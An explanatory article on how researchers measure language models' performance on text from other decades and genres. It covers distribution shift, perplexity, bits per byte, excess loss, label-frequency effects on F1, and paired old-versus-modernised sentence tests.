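# Testing language models on texts from other decades and other genres

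## What changes between periods and genres, and how it is measured

A language model is a program that learns the patterns of written language from a very large collection of text, mostly recent and mostly from the web. People also use these models on other writing, such as newspapers from the 1890s, the archives of trading companies, parliamentary debates and this week's social media posts. Researchers test how much of what a model has learned applies to such texts by measuring how well it predicts the words, or how often its labels match a trained reader's.

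A short newspaper item shows how a model could misread an older text. On 10 February 1893 the Ashburton Guardian's *Indigent Immigrants* reported a resolution by the Trades Council in Wellington, New Zealand, which viewed with alarm "the threatened influx of alien pauper labour into the Australian colonies" and feared that "such aliens" would eventually reach New Zealand. The machine-made transcription has "Ageht-Gwnerai" for Agent-General and "buch" for such, so the spelling alone may mislead a model. "Alien" now suggests visitors from space or American immigration law, but in 1893 it was the ordinary word for a foreigner. The tone is that of committee minutes, which is easy to mistake for neutrality. The resolution never names the people it refers to, though an earlier sentence in the item mentions "indigent Jews". The Spectator (1991) reprinted an 1891 passage whose writer agreed that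 the British agitation over aliens was really an agitation against Jews. A model that has to classify the item by social group could therefore pick foreigners, the poor or Jews, and each choice would be defensible.

A day later, the Conservative politician James Lowther spoke to the House of Commons about "alien paupers" and the wishes of "the labouring classes", a phrase with no exact equivalent now (Hansard, *Destitute Aliens (Immigration)*). A strong current model may interpret all of this correctly, but only a test can show whether it does.

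### How a model learns, and how to measure what is unfamiliar

Language models learn by predicting words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), begins with the simplest method, counting. In a collection of questions people asked a restaurant information system, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so a model built on those questions gives "to" a probability of 608/927, or 0.66, after "want". Large neural models replace the table of counts with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the program compares the model's probabilities with the word that comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. The model's only standard of normal English is therefore what was frequent in its training text.

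Jurafsky and Martin show how much models depend on their training text by generating sentences from one set of models trained on Shakespeare and another trained on 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The two sets of sentences share almost nothing, even short phrases, and they conclude that such models are nearly useless as predictors when training and test texts differ that much. Modern models are less brittle because they are trained on far more text and split words into smaller pieces called tokens, which lets them process any string. A model can process "Ageht-Gwnerai", but only as a series of fragments that rarely or never appeared in that order in its training text.

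Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each token of a text. For a text of N tokens, it is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, raised to the power −1/N. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language of three words. A model trained on text that is mostly "red" gives red a probability of 0.8, and green and blue 0.1 each. The text "red red red red blue" then has a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, and its perplexity is 0.04096 to the power −1/5, or about 1.89. On "blue blue blue blue red", the same model has a perplexity of about 6.6. A model that gave each colour a probability of one third would have a perplexity of 3 on either text, so training on mostly red text made the model worse than uniform guessing on the blue text.

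Perplexity is calculated per token, so it isn't directly comparable between models that split the same text into different tokens. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing a model's total loss, in bits, by the size of the raw text. *Byte Language Models* (2026), one of several recent papers that use this measure, defines it as the number of tokens per byte times the average loss per token, divided by ln 2 to convert natural logarithms into bits. Suppose one model splits a 100-byte sentence into 25 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, which is 4 bits per token. Another splits it into 50 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, which is 2 bits per token. Both total 100 bits, so both models score 1 bit per byte even though their perplexities differ by a factor of four.

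Researchers disagree about whether bits per byte is a fair way to compare models with different tokenisers. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenisers, treats the measure as directly comparable across them because the byte count depends only on the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, argue against this using models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. These models should all score the same, but on English web text those with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens score best, and two published tokenisers with equally large vocabularies differ by 0.88 bits per byte. Among 85 trained models with different tokenisers, Schaeffer and Koyejo also found only weak correlations between bits per byte and test scores, the strongest being −0.30. A small gap in bits per byte between two models with different tokenisers is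 therefore weak evidence that one of them handles old text better.

When a study runs one model over many texts, differences in its scores can come from the texts themselves, because some are harder for any model to predict. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) point out that perplexity rises in months with longer documents, whatever the model's training period. They therefore compared each result with that of a control model whose training data included the test period. Excess loss, the extra error of a model trained on the wrong year, is based on the same reasoning.

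### Three things that can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Temporal shift arises because the texts come from different periods, and genre shift because they are of different kinds, such as newspaper articles and tweets. Text of a kind that is absent or rare in the training data is called out-of-distribution text. Period and genre tend to change together. Tweets, for example, exist only from recent years, so comparing old newspapers with new tweets cannot separate the effect of period from the effect of genre.

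Let x be a text and y its correct label, for instance "about immigration". A change of period or genre can alter P(x), how common a text is; P(y), how common a label is; and P(y|x), the probability that a label is correct given the text. P₁ refers to the training data and P₂ to the test data.

The input text can change while the labelling rule stays put:

P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x), but P₁(y|x) = P₂(y|x)

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of texts changes but the correct label for a given text does not. A newspaper article from 1893 has "alien pauper labour" where a present-day one has "migrant workers", but both are about immigration. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example from genre: two social media platforms have different mixes of posts, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either.

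The frequency of each label can also change:

P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y), but P₁(x|y) = P₂(x|y)

This is label shift, and it occurs in newspapers. *Newswire* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2024) collects a century of American news agency articles and tags their topics. Crime coverage was high during Prohibition, and coverage of protest and of the civil rights movement peaked in the 1960s. A classifier that learned how common each topic was in 1925 would label too many articles from 1965 as crime, even if crime reports read the same in both years.

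In concept shift, the correct label changes for the same words:

P₁(y|x) ≠ P₂(y|x), but P₁(x) = P₂(x)

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, illustrate concept shift between genres with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Between periods, concept shift often follows a change in social categories, as when a name for a group goes from neutral description to insult. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(y|x), the probability of a label given the text, while many other researchers, including Holzinger and Colletti (2026) in *Drift Happens*, use it for a change in P(y), the overall probability of each label.

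Holzinger and Colletti add that these shifts rarely occur alone. One reason is that the frequency of a label is the sum, over all texts, of P(y|x) × P(x), so when the mix of texts changes, the mix of labels usually changes too.

Concept shift is the hardest of the three to handle. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels relate to texts, and a model needs further learning, perhaps from new labelled examples, to capture what has changed. Hupkes and colleagues describe a way around this, which is to add the missing information to the input. Adding the note "from a mascara review" to the text, for example, removes the contradiction. A date can do the same for an old newspaper, provided the model has learned how usage differed in that year. Researchers must still decide whether the right answer is the one a reader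 would have given in 1893 or the one a reader would give now, and they need to report that choice because a score means little without it.

### Unfamiliar language and missing facts

A model may fail on a tweet from 2026 because it mentions an event that happened after the training data ended, or on an article from 1880 because the model misreads an idiom, even if its training data contains every relevant fact. The passage in The Spectator refers to foreigners who "come upon the rates". In 1891 this meant living on poor relief paid for by local taxes, but today "rates" suggests interest or prices. A model that misreads the phrase misses the passage's argument that hardly any of the immigrants lived on poor relief.

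Lazaridou and colleagues offer evidence mostly about missing facts. They trained a model on news up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. English grammar had hardly changed in that time, and the model's predictions worsened fastest for proper nouns and numbers. Perplexity was about 110 on 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern", compared with 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time one of these words appeared in an article, but fell to 76 the second time if the first appearance was still in the model's context.

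So a passage that supplies a missing name can correct much of the error, at least in predicting that name. An unfamiliar idiom is harder to fix this way, because the words are already in the text and the model assigns them the wrong meaning. The two kinds of failure can overlap. To understand "the Premier" in the Ashburton item, a reader needs both the political vocabulary of a British colony and the name of the man who held the office. But a single score that combines both kinds of failure doesn't show whether a model needs newer information or more old text.

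### Scoring labels and the people who assign them

In many of the tests, the model assigns labels, and the usual score is macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the model finds. It equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

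A hypothetical classifier for speeches hostile to immigrants correctly labels 80% of the hostile speeches and 90% of the rest. In a test of 1,000 speeches, half of them hostile, it produces 400 hits, 100 misses and 50 false alarms. F1 is 800/950, or 0.84, for "hostile" and 0.86 for "not hostile", so macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.85.

If only 100 of the 1,000 speeches from another decade are hostile, and the classifier recognises each kind exactly as well as before, it makes 80 hits, 20 misses and 90 false alarms. F1 for "hostile" drops to 0.59, F1 for "not hostile" rises to 0.94, and macro-F1 falls to 0.76. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, rises from 0.85 to 0.89.

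Only the frequency of the labels has changed, not how the classifier processes the texts. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts* that accuracy, precision and F1 all change with label frequency, and they recommend monitoring recall and specificity instead (the 80% and the 90% in the example). A fall in macro-F1 from one decade to another therefore does not by itself prove that the older language is harder for a model.

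The correct labels come from people, and people disagree. Cohen's kappa measures annotator agreement after a correction for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each mark 20 of the same 100 speeches as hostile, and 12 speeches are marked by both, then 72 are marked by neither and the annotators agree on 84% of the speeches. Had they each assigned 20 hostile labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% on average. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

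Even specialists find it harder to agree about old texts. In *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*, Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer (2025) had pairs of trained historians mark events in records of the Dutch East India Company from the 17th and 18th centuries. Agreement was 71% on four documents and 84% on the other eleven. Some of the answers counted as model errors in such a test will therefore be ones on which two historians would also have disagreed.

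### Two kinds of model, and where the shift enters

Verkijk and colleagues worked with encoder models, of which BERT is the best known. An encoder model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of it. It doesn't generate text, so researchers get labels by adding a small classifier and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, continue a text token by token. Researchers often prompt them without changing their parameters, using an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples, and take the label from the reply.

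The same wrong answer can mean different things for a fine-tuned model and a prompted one. The Dutch project's guidelines count "the king's widow" as a mention of an event, because it implies that the king is dead. Fine-tuning gives an encoder model hundreds of chances to learn such conventions. A prompted model has only the instructions, so it may understand 18th-century Dutch well but define "event" differently. But the encoder models in that study are very small by current standards, with between 109 and 279 million parameters, so their failures are weak evidence about the largest generative models.

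Hupkes and colleagues devised GenBench, a scheme for classifying tests of generalisation. It sorts studies by their motive, the type of generalisation they test, the kind of shift, whether the shift occurs naturally or the researchers constructed it, and the shift's locus. Types of generalisation include generalisation across languages, tasks and domains, with time as a special case of domain. The locus is the stages between which the shift occurs, which can be pretraining (the long initial training on general text), fine-tuning (if there is any) and testing.

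For historical text, it matters a great deal which stages of training and testing the shift falls between. One of the models in the Dutch study was pretrained on contemporary Dutch and fine-tuned on the company archive, a shift of several centuries. Verkijk and colleagues then tested it on a document held out from fine-tuning, from another year and often on another subject, so there could be a further shift between fine-tuning and testing. A good score may mean that the pretraining carried over to old Dutch, or that the fine-tuning made up for the difference. A prompted model skips fine-tuning, so the shift can only fall between pretraining and testing.

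When Hupkes and colleagues applied the scheme to 619 experiments from 449 papers, they found that most concerned only the step from training or fine-tuning to testing. They also found a growing share of experiments with what they call assumed shift, where researchers assume that the test text differs in kind from the training data without comparing the two. Often researchers cannot compare them because companies do not publish the training data.

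It is risky to assume that a text is out-of-distribution just because it is old. American books from before 1929 are out of copyright, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open training collection, includes such books, among them more than 130,000 English-language books from the Library of Congress as uncorrected machine transcriptions. The Ashburton item is also on a public website, including the garbled "Ageht-Gwnerai".

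### Newspapers, parliamentary records and social media

Newspaper archives offer the most text. Silcock and colleagues started from 138 million front-page articles in American local papers and extracted 2.7 million distinct news agency reports from 1878 to 1977. Articles are short, averaging about 500 words in the modern collections that Lazaridou and colleagues used, and the Ashburton Guardian item has 131. OCR, the software that turns page images into text, introduces errors. In one digitised archive of the Associated Press, Silcock and colleagues found that it typically got more than half the characters wrong. Page-level transcription can also run neighbouring columns together. Papers across the country printed the same agency reports, and local editors cut them to fit, so one report may appear a hundred times in slightly different versions. A careless split can then put one copy in the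 training set and another in the test set.

Parliamentary records are more orderly. Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, goes back to 1803 and usually gives the date and the speaker, so it is convenient for following one institution over a long period. Contributions range from one-line interruptions to hour-long speeches. The 1893 debate on destitute aliens fills about 70 printed columns, and even an abridged extract of Lowther's speech runs to more than a thousand words. Hansard contains transcription errors too, such as "Loudon" for "London" and "at Ordered employment" for "afforded employment". By convention, members do not name each other, so a reader has to know that Lowther's "the right hon. Baronet the Member for the Forest of Dean" was Sir Charles Dilke. The older volumes are also not fully verbatim, because Hansard relied heavily on newspaper accounts until it became a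 full official report in 1909.

Social media posts are the shortest texts and cover the shortest span, less than a quarter of a century. Twitter, now X, opened in 2006 with a limit of 140 characters. Posts have no scanning errors, but their spelling varies freely and dialect is common. Jurafsky and Martin quote the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", in which "den" means "then" and "finna", from African American English, means that something is about to happen. They also give an example in Nigerian Pidgin that many readers of standard English would not understand. A post may also depend on a picture, or on an earlier message that its author has since deleted, in which case neither the model nor the annotator has the whole text.

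## Training on one year and testing on another

To separate the effect of time from that of genre, researchers take texts of one genre, sort them by year, train a separate model on each year's texts and test every model on every year. Ten years of text give ten models and a hundred scores. Each model must be trained on the same amount of text, because a model trained on more text usually predicts better, whatever year the text comes from.

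*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) fixes the test period for each task and varies only the period of the training data, because some years' texts are harder for any model. The gap in performance between a model trained on another period and one trained on the test period is then a kind of "regret" for having trained on the wrong years.

### Predicting the news two years ahead

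Lazaridou and colleagues ran a version of this test on two collections of news articles and one of scientific abstracts. They trained a time-stratified model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text. They chose the control's text by starting with the most recent documents and working backwards, so it included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 held-out documents from those two years, 1,000 for each month.

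The time-stratified model's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on the smaller news collection (22.45 against 21.11), 8% higher on the abstracts and 16% higher on the larger news collection. More than a third of the control's training documents in the larger news collection came from the test period, compared with 6% in the smaller one. This gave the control a much bigger advantage there, so the 16% gap doesn't mean that the larger collection's language changed faster.

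The penalty grew over the test months, faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. To study longer gaps, Lazaridou and colleagues kept the 2018–2019 test and trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, moving the end of the training period back six months at a time until it reached September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the gap widened, and they found the same pattern with earlier test years and in German news. A model with 60% more parameters made better predictions overall, but its penalty grew just as fast, and by late 2019 it did worse than the smaller control model. At 448 million parameters it was still small, so the result is weak evidence about whether the penalty would grow more slowly for a far larger model.

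The same effect can distort a benchmark that stays in use for years. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) gave researchers a free, fixed set of news text for comparing models, and already listed the match between training and test data among the main influences on performance. In *No News is Good News* (2021), Ngo, Araújo and colleagues pointed out that the benchmark's sentences came from a 2011 collection of news. They trained three models of 128 million parameters on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, one each on samples from 2013, 2016 and 2020. The later the sample, the worse the model predicted the benchmark. Ngo and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop treating the benchmark as a measure of general language modelling ability.

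That conclusion holds whatever the cause, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of time itself, because it has only one test set and the later samples may have contained less news. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) found that the shares of news and Wikipedia pages in its Common Crawl data dropped sharply in 2017. Some of the performance loss between the 2016 and 2020 models could therefore come from a change in the archive's mix of genres.

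### A table of losses

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran the full design in October 2026. They used three training collections, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which different teams had filtered from Common Crawl in different ways. The collections all start in 2013 and end in 2025, 2022 and 2024 respectively. For every year of each collection, Thomas and colleagues trained a new model with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, then tested it on every year of the same collection. The models shared one architecture, tokeniser and training schedule, so their perplexities are directly comparable.

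They write L(s,t) for the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. Excess loss compares it with the loss of the model that trained on the test year:

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

The losses in this table are invented, to show how to read such results:

| Training year | Loss on 2014 text | Loss on 2018 text | Loss on 2022 text |
|---|---|---|---|
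| 2014 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 3.40 |
| 2018 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| 2022 | 3.12 | 3.09 | 3.10 |

The 2014 model's loss rises by 0.40, from 3.00 on 2014 text to 3.40 on 2022 text. The 2022 model has a loss of 3.10 on 2022 text, so the 2014 model's excess loss there is 3.40 − 3.10 = 0.30, which means a perplexity about 35% higher. In the other direction, the 2022 model has almost the same loss on 2014 text (3.12) as on its own year, but the 2014 model's loss on that text is 3.00. The 2022 model's excess loss is therefore 0.12, or about 13% more perplexity. The asymmetry between the two years is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

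In all three real collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between years widened. As in the invented table, models did worse on text from after their training year than on text from before it.

One likely reason for the asymmetry is that old pages stay on the web. These experiments date a page by the year Common Crawl collected it, and Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, note that a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. The 2022 crawl therefore contains a good deal of text from 2014, while the 2014 crawl contains none from 2022. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports how much old text can matter. Across 13 models, the date at which perplexity on dated Wikipedia text was lowest differed from the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average. For one model whose data ended in December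 2023, perplexity was lowest on text from October 2018.

The asymmetry could also come from better training data. Excess loss corrects for the difficulty of the test year but not for the quality of the training year. Suppose the 2022 crawl covered more of the web, and this alone lowered the 2022 model's loss by 0.05 on every year's text. Without that advantage, the model's losses in the table would be 3.17, 3.14 and 3.15. The forward excess loss would be 0.25 and the backward one 0.17, so the asymmetry would be 0.08 instead of 0.18. The two excess losses add up to 0.42 either way, so their sum is a safer measure of the distance between two years than either one alone.

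Crawl coverage changed in 2017, when Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of distinct sites doubled that year in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections, and that the mix of subjects changed more sharply than in any other year. An excess loss between 2015 and 2019 therefore reflects a change in where the crawler went as well as any change in what people wrote. Coverage is unlikely to explain all of the excess loss, which grows smoothly, because coverage changed abruptly. AI-written text also complicates the comparison, since its estimated share in the two collections that run past 2022 rose sharply after ChatGPT's release.

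Li and colleagues studied the same question with larger models, of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained a model on 114 monthly web crawls in order, from May 2013 to July 2024, saved a copy after each month, and compared each copy's loss with that of a model trained on all the months together. For the longest run of the larger model, the average gap was 0.145 on later months (the forward gap) and 0.082 on earlier months (the backward gap). When they drew half of each month's training text from earlier months, the backward gap fell to 0.007, but the forward gap was 0.151. A developer can therefore largely close the gap on older web text by training on more of it, but this does not close the gap on text written later. The forward gap is somewhat inflated because the early copies had also read less text in total.

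In the same run, the forward gap was 0.099 on news pages and 0.059 on Wikipedia, both smaller than on the web as a whole. If new events were the main cause of the gap, it should have been largest on news pages. A changing mix of sites and page formats would explain the result better.

None of these collections covers much more than a decade, and English spelling and grammar hardly changed between 2013 and 2025, so extending the smooth curve back to 1893 would be guesswork. The same experiment could in principle cover that period, and researchers have trained historical language models using only text from before a chosen date, but digitised newspapers are much scarcer than web pages and full of scanning errors. The models in these studies are also small, because a table of 12 years requires training 12 models from scratch. Nobody has published such a table for models as large as the leading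 commercial ones.

### From loss to wrong answers

A higher loss doesn't show how many more questions a model will get wrong. Yan and colleagues trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each crawl year from 2013 to 2024, and gave them seven standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. After instruction training, the average score was 39.4 for the 2013 model and 41.8 for the 2024 model, a small difference for eleven years of web text. But these tests mostly cover subjects that don't depend on the year, such as common sense and school science. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 2013, 2017 and 2024 models all scored between 23% and 24%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test was too hard for models of this size to tell us whether the training year matters.

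Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text with cutoffs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from different years, for five tasks drawn from news, Twitter and science. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining and test data, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same period as the test data. They fell by 2.8 points, about seven times as much, for each year between the fine-tuning and test data. For someone who wants to label an archive, the age of the labelled examples therefore matters more than the age of the pretraining data, at least over gaps of a few years.

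Longpre and colleagues also found this asymmetry: performance fell more steeply when the test data were newer than the pretraining data. The time gap between pretraining and test data had almost no effect on a model with 20 million parameters. They suggest that the gap affects larger models more because these models pick up more subtle information about time, but they compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

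Raw accuracy can exaggerate the asymmetry. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports on classifiers of court decisions from three periods, from before the war to after the full-scale invasion. The classifiers averaged 81.0% on periods earlier than their training data and 66.5% on later ones. The paper plausibly attributes this gap to courts still applying pre-war statutes, while old decisions contain nothing about laws passed later. But two large general models, prompted without labelled examples from either period, also scored 25 to 29 points lower on the most recent decisions than on the pre-war ones, so the recent decisions may simply be harder to classify.

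In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), an encoder model fine-tuned on decisions from the full-scale war did better on pre-war decisions than on wartime ones. This odd result arose because the pre-war test set was easier. Subtracting the score of a model trained on pre-war decisions would have removed most of the difference.

### Questions about events after training

Tests on future events mostly measure missing facts, though they have the advantage that no model can have read the answers. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshBench, which combines two such tests. In the first, a model predicts newly published text and is scored by its surprisal in bits per character, which for English is nearly the same as bits per byte. In the second, it answers questions from a forecasting site, such as which range President Biden's approval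 rating would fall into on 7 June 2024.

On the text test, surprise rose over time for BBC news but stayed flat for new Wikipedia articles. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 500 samples by content, and it classed 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical and 92% of the BBC texts as recent. A Wikipedia article published in 2017, such as "History of India", may contain no new information, so a recent publication date is of little use unless the subject is recent too. For scientific abstracts, surprise fell sharply around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to researchers writing more like ChatGPT, which made the newer abstracts easier for models to predict.

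On the forecasting questions, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 answered 66% correctly for the period before its release and 43% for July and August 2024. Language change is very unlikely to be the reason, since a model from 2020 would have understood the wording of the approval question but lacked four years of polls. The BBC scores are more ambiguous, because a new politician's name and a new phrase both count as surprise.

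In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) object that FreshBench has only 2,769 questions, few of them from early years and many of poor quality. They had language models write 31,510 questions from daily news published between January 2020 and December 2024. Over those five years, the tested models' accuracy fell by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent news articles could raise their scores, but accuracy still declined over time.

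If missing facts were the whole problem, the articles should have flattened the curve. But the articles may not have included the relevant fact, and forecasting is difficult even for a well-informed reader. The models that wrote the questions also changed in autumn 2024, which could have made the questions from the last few months easier or harder.

Two tests by Lazaridou and colleagues separate the two causes better. In one, models had to say from memory who held various government offices in 2019, and accuracy dropped substantially as the end of their training data moved back towards 2012. In the other, models read a news article from 2009 and answered questions about it. A model trained on news up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47, so a year's difference in training data didn't matter when the article supplied the facts. But a year is a very short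 time for a language, and the result doesn't carry over to articles that are a century old.

### Reporting scores by date

Most benchmarks mix items from many years and report one average. Thomas and colleagues argue that researchers should keep the dates and report scores over time. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, which the models had to answer from memory. Both versions did better on later articles. They did worse on later papers in SCIDOCA, which covers 2012 to 2025 and where a model has to match the gaps in a scientific paragraph with the papers it cites.

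The same model can thus score higher on later texts in one task and lower in another. All the news articles were years old when GPT-5.6 appeared, so missing recent facts cannot explain the rise in its news scores. The web may contain more about the later events. The fall on SCIDOCA could have a simple cause, such as longer reference lists, which would give the model more candidates to choose from.

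To see whether dates help in practice, Thomas and colleagues tested 13 open models on 12 dated collections, ranging from patents to medical abstracts. They ran six of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 19 systems in all, and then tried to predict each system's score for the following year. Using the average of all earlier years as the prediction gave an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the most recent year's score and 1.9 for a forecasting program called Chronos-2. Older scores gave larger errors. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems released month by month, the average of all past months missed the next month's score by 15.5 points, and the latest month's score missed it by 8.5.

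Even a one-point improvement can change which model a researcher picks. When models sorted scientific papers by subject from their titles, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest long-run average for all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to predict, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on was the best model in ten of them. The average still reflected the early years, when Llama had been ahead.

Across the ten collections with usable monthly dates, a model's score in the latest month predicted its next month's score better than its long-run average did. The latest scores were worse for picking the best model, however, because most of the improvement in prediction came from errors that all the models shared.

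Thomas and colleagues focus on the near future, but the case for reporting scores by date is at least as strong for old text. A historian with newspapers from the 1890s needs to know how well a model performs on text from that decade, and an average over a century could hide a poor result.

Scores grouped by date don't explain why a model did better on material from one period than another. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles written by people, reports accuracy by posting date and separates out 254 puzzles posted from May 2026 onwards, after the training cutoffs of six of the nine models tested. Its results don't show whether a difference in accuracy between old and new puzzles arises because the older ones were in the training data or because the difficulty of the puzzles changed.

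*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff is not evidence of exposure, though it is often treated as such. Four leading models failed the usual before-and-after check on questions whose answers were all decided after their training had ended, so memorised answers cannot have been the cause. Models have more relevant knowledge about the time near their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as exposure when scores are plotted by date. Zhang and Stadie prove that such scores alone cannot distinguish either effect from real skill. Separating them across the whole period requires a matched control known to be free of the answers.

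## Old spelling, old words and scanning errors

When researchers train a model on texts from one year and test it on texts from another, the subjects change along with the language. They can keep the content fixed by testing the model on both the historical form of a sentence and a modernised version. In such a paired-text test, a difference between the two scores should come from spelling, vocabulary or sentence structure.

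Late medieval writers spelled "through" in more than 500 ways and "she" in 64, according to an atlas cited in *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025). Print made spelling more regular, but books from the 17th and 18th centuries still contain letters no longer used, such as the long s (ſ), which looks like an f without its full crossbar.

### The same sentence in old and modern form

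Levchenko (2026) used three sets of sentence pairs in *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* The main set has 732 sentences from five Italian books printed between 1610 and 1689, including a religious treatise, a biography and an academic preface. These editions exist mostly as page images, so they are less likely to be in models' training data. Levchenko used language models to transcribe the pages and checked the results against the scans. GPT-5-mini then wrote a modern version of each sentence, and Levchenko checked by hand that it kept the meaning.

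The second set has 374 sentences from Russian books printed between 1752 and 1801, with letters that Russian no longer uses. The third set, a control, has 400 sentences from the 1840–42 edition of Alessandro Manzoni's *I promessi sposi*. The novel is old, but its spelling is nearly modern, and it is so central to Italian literature that it is very probably in the models' training data.

| Texts | Token inflation | Mean perplexity, old and modern | Mean ratio per sentence | Embedding similarity |
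|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, 1610–1689 | 27.5% | 115.5 and 51.8 | 2.42 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Russian, 1752–1801 | 25.1–36.3% | 38.2 and 36.7 | 1.25 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Manzoni, 1840–42 | about 0% | 41.5 and 26.6 | 1.70 | 0.92–0.99 |

Token inflation is the number of extra tokens a model needs for the old version of a text. OpenAI's tokeniser split the old Italian sentences into 62,870 tokens, 27.5% more than the 49,314 for the modern versions. Anyone who pays by the token pays that much more for the old version, and less of a book fits into the model's context.

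The extra tokens have different causes in Russian and Italian. Some of the old Russian letters are missing from the tokeniser's vocabulary, so it encodes them byte by byte. The vocabulary includes the ſ found in the Italian texts, but the letter is so rare in modern text that the tokeniser never learned longer pieces containing it, so it breaks words with ſ into smaller pieces. When Levchenko replaced every ſ with an s, about 79% of the extra Italian tokens disappeared. Most of the rest came from archaic words and sentence forms.

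Levchenko measured perplexity with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and averaged the old-to-modern ratio over the sentence pairs. The ratio was 1.25 for the Russian texts and 2.42 for the Italian texts, although their token inflation was similar. Levchenko concludes that the number of extra tokens is a poor indicator of how hard a text is to predict.

In the five Italian books, token inflation is always between 26% and 30%, but the perplexity ratio ranges from 1.81 for a book of 1689 to 3.22 for one of 1687. Two years of language change cannot explain that difference. Levchenko attributes it to genre, since the harder book is an academic preface and the easier one is a set of descriptive portraits. But there is only one book per genre, and only 75 and 36 sentences come from these two, so the difference could equally be between authors.

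Sentence length also affects perplexity. A 31-character fragment with an abbreviated title had a perplexity of 2,697.5, while a 239-character sentence from the religious treatise had a perplexity of 17.1 despite being full of old spellings. A model has almost no context for predicting the first few words of a sentence, and those words make up most of a short fragment.

### Surprise per token and surprise per sentence

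Perplexity can mislead here, as it does when comparing models with different tokenisers, because it is an average per token. When a tokeniser breaks an old word into five pieces, the last few are often easy to guess from the first, which pulls the average down. It is safer to compare the total surprise in bits, which is the number of tokens times the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity.

For the Russian set, Levchenko gives both the token counts and the perplexities for Qwen 2.5:

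old version: 7,892 × log₂ 38.2 = 7,892 × 5.26 ≈ 41,500 bits

modern version: 6,311 × log₂ 36.7 = 6,311 × 5.20 ≈ 32,800 bits

The old version's mean perplexity is only 4% higher, but its total surprise is about 26% higher, or 23 bits more for an average sentence. These totals are approximate because 38.2 and 36.7 are averages over sentences, not the perplexity of the whole set. Total surprise is still the better comparison because both versions have the same content, so mean perplexity considerably understates how much harder old Russian spelling makes the text to predict.

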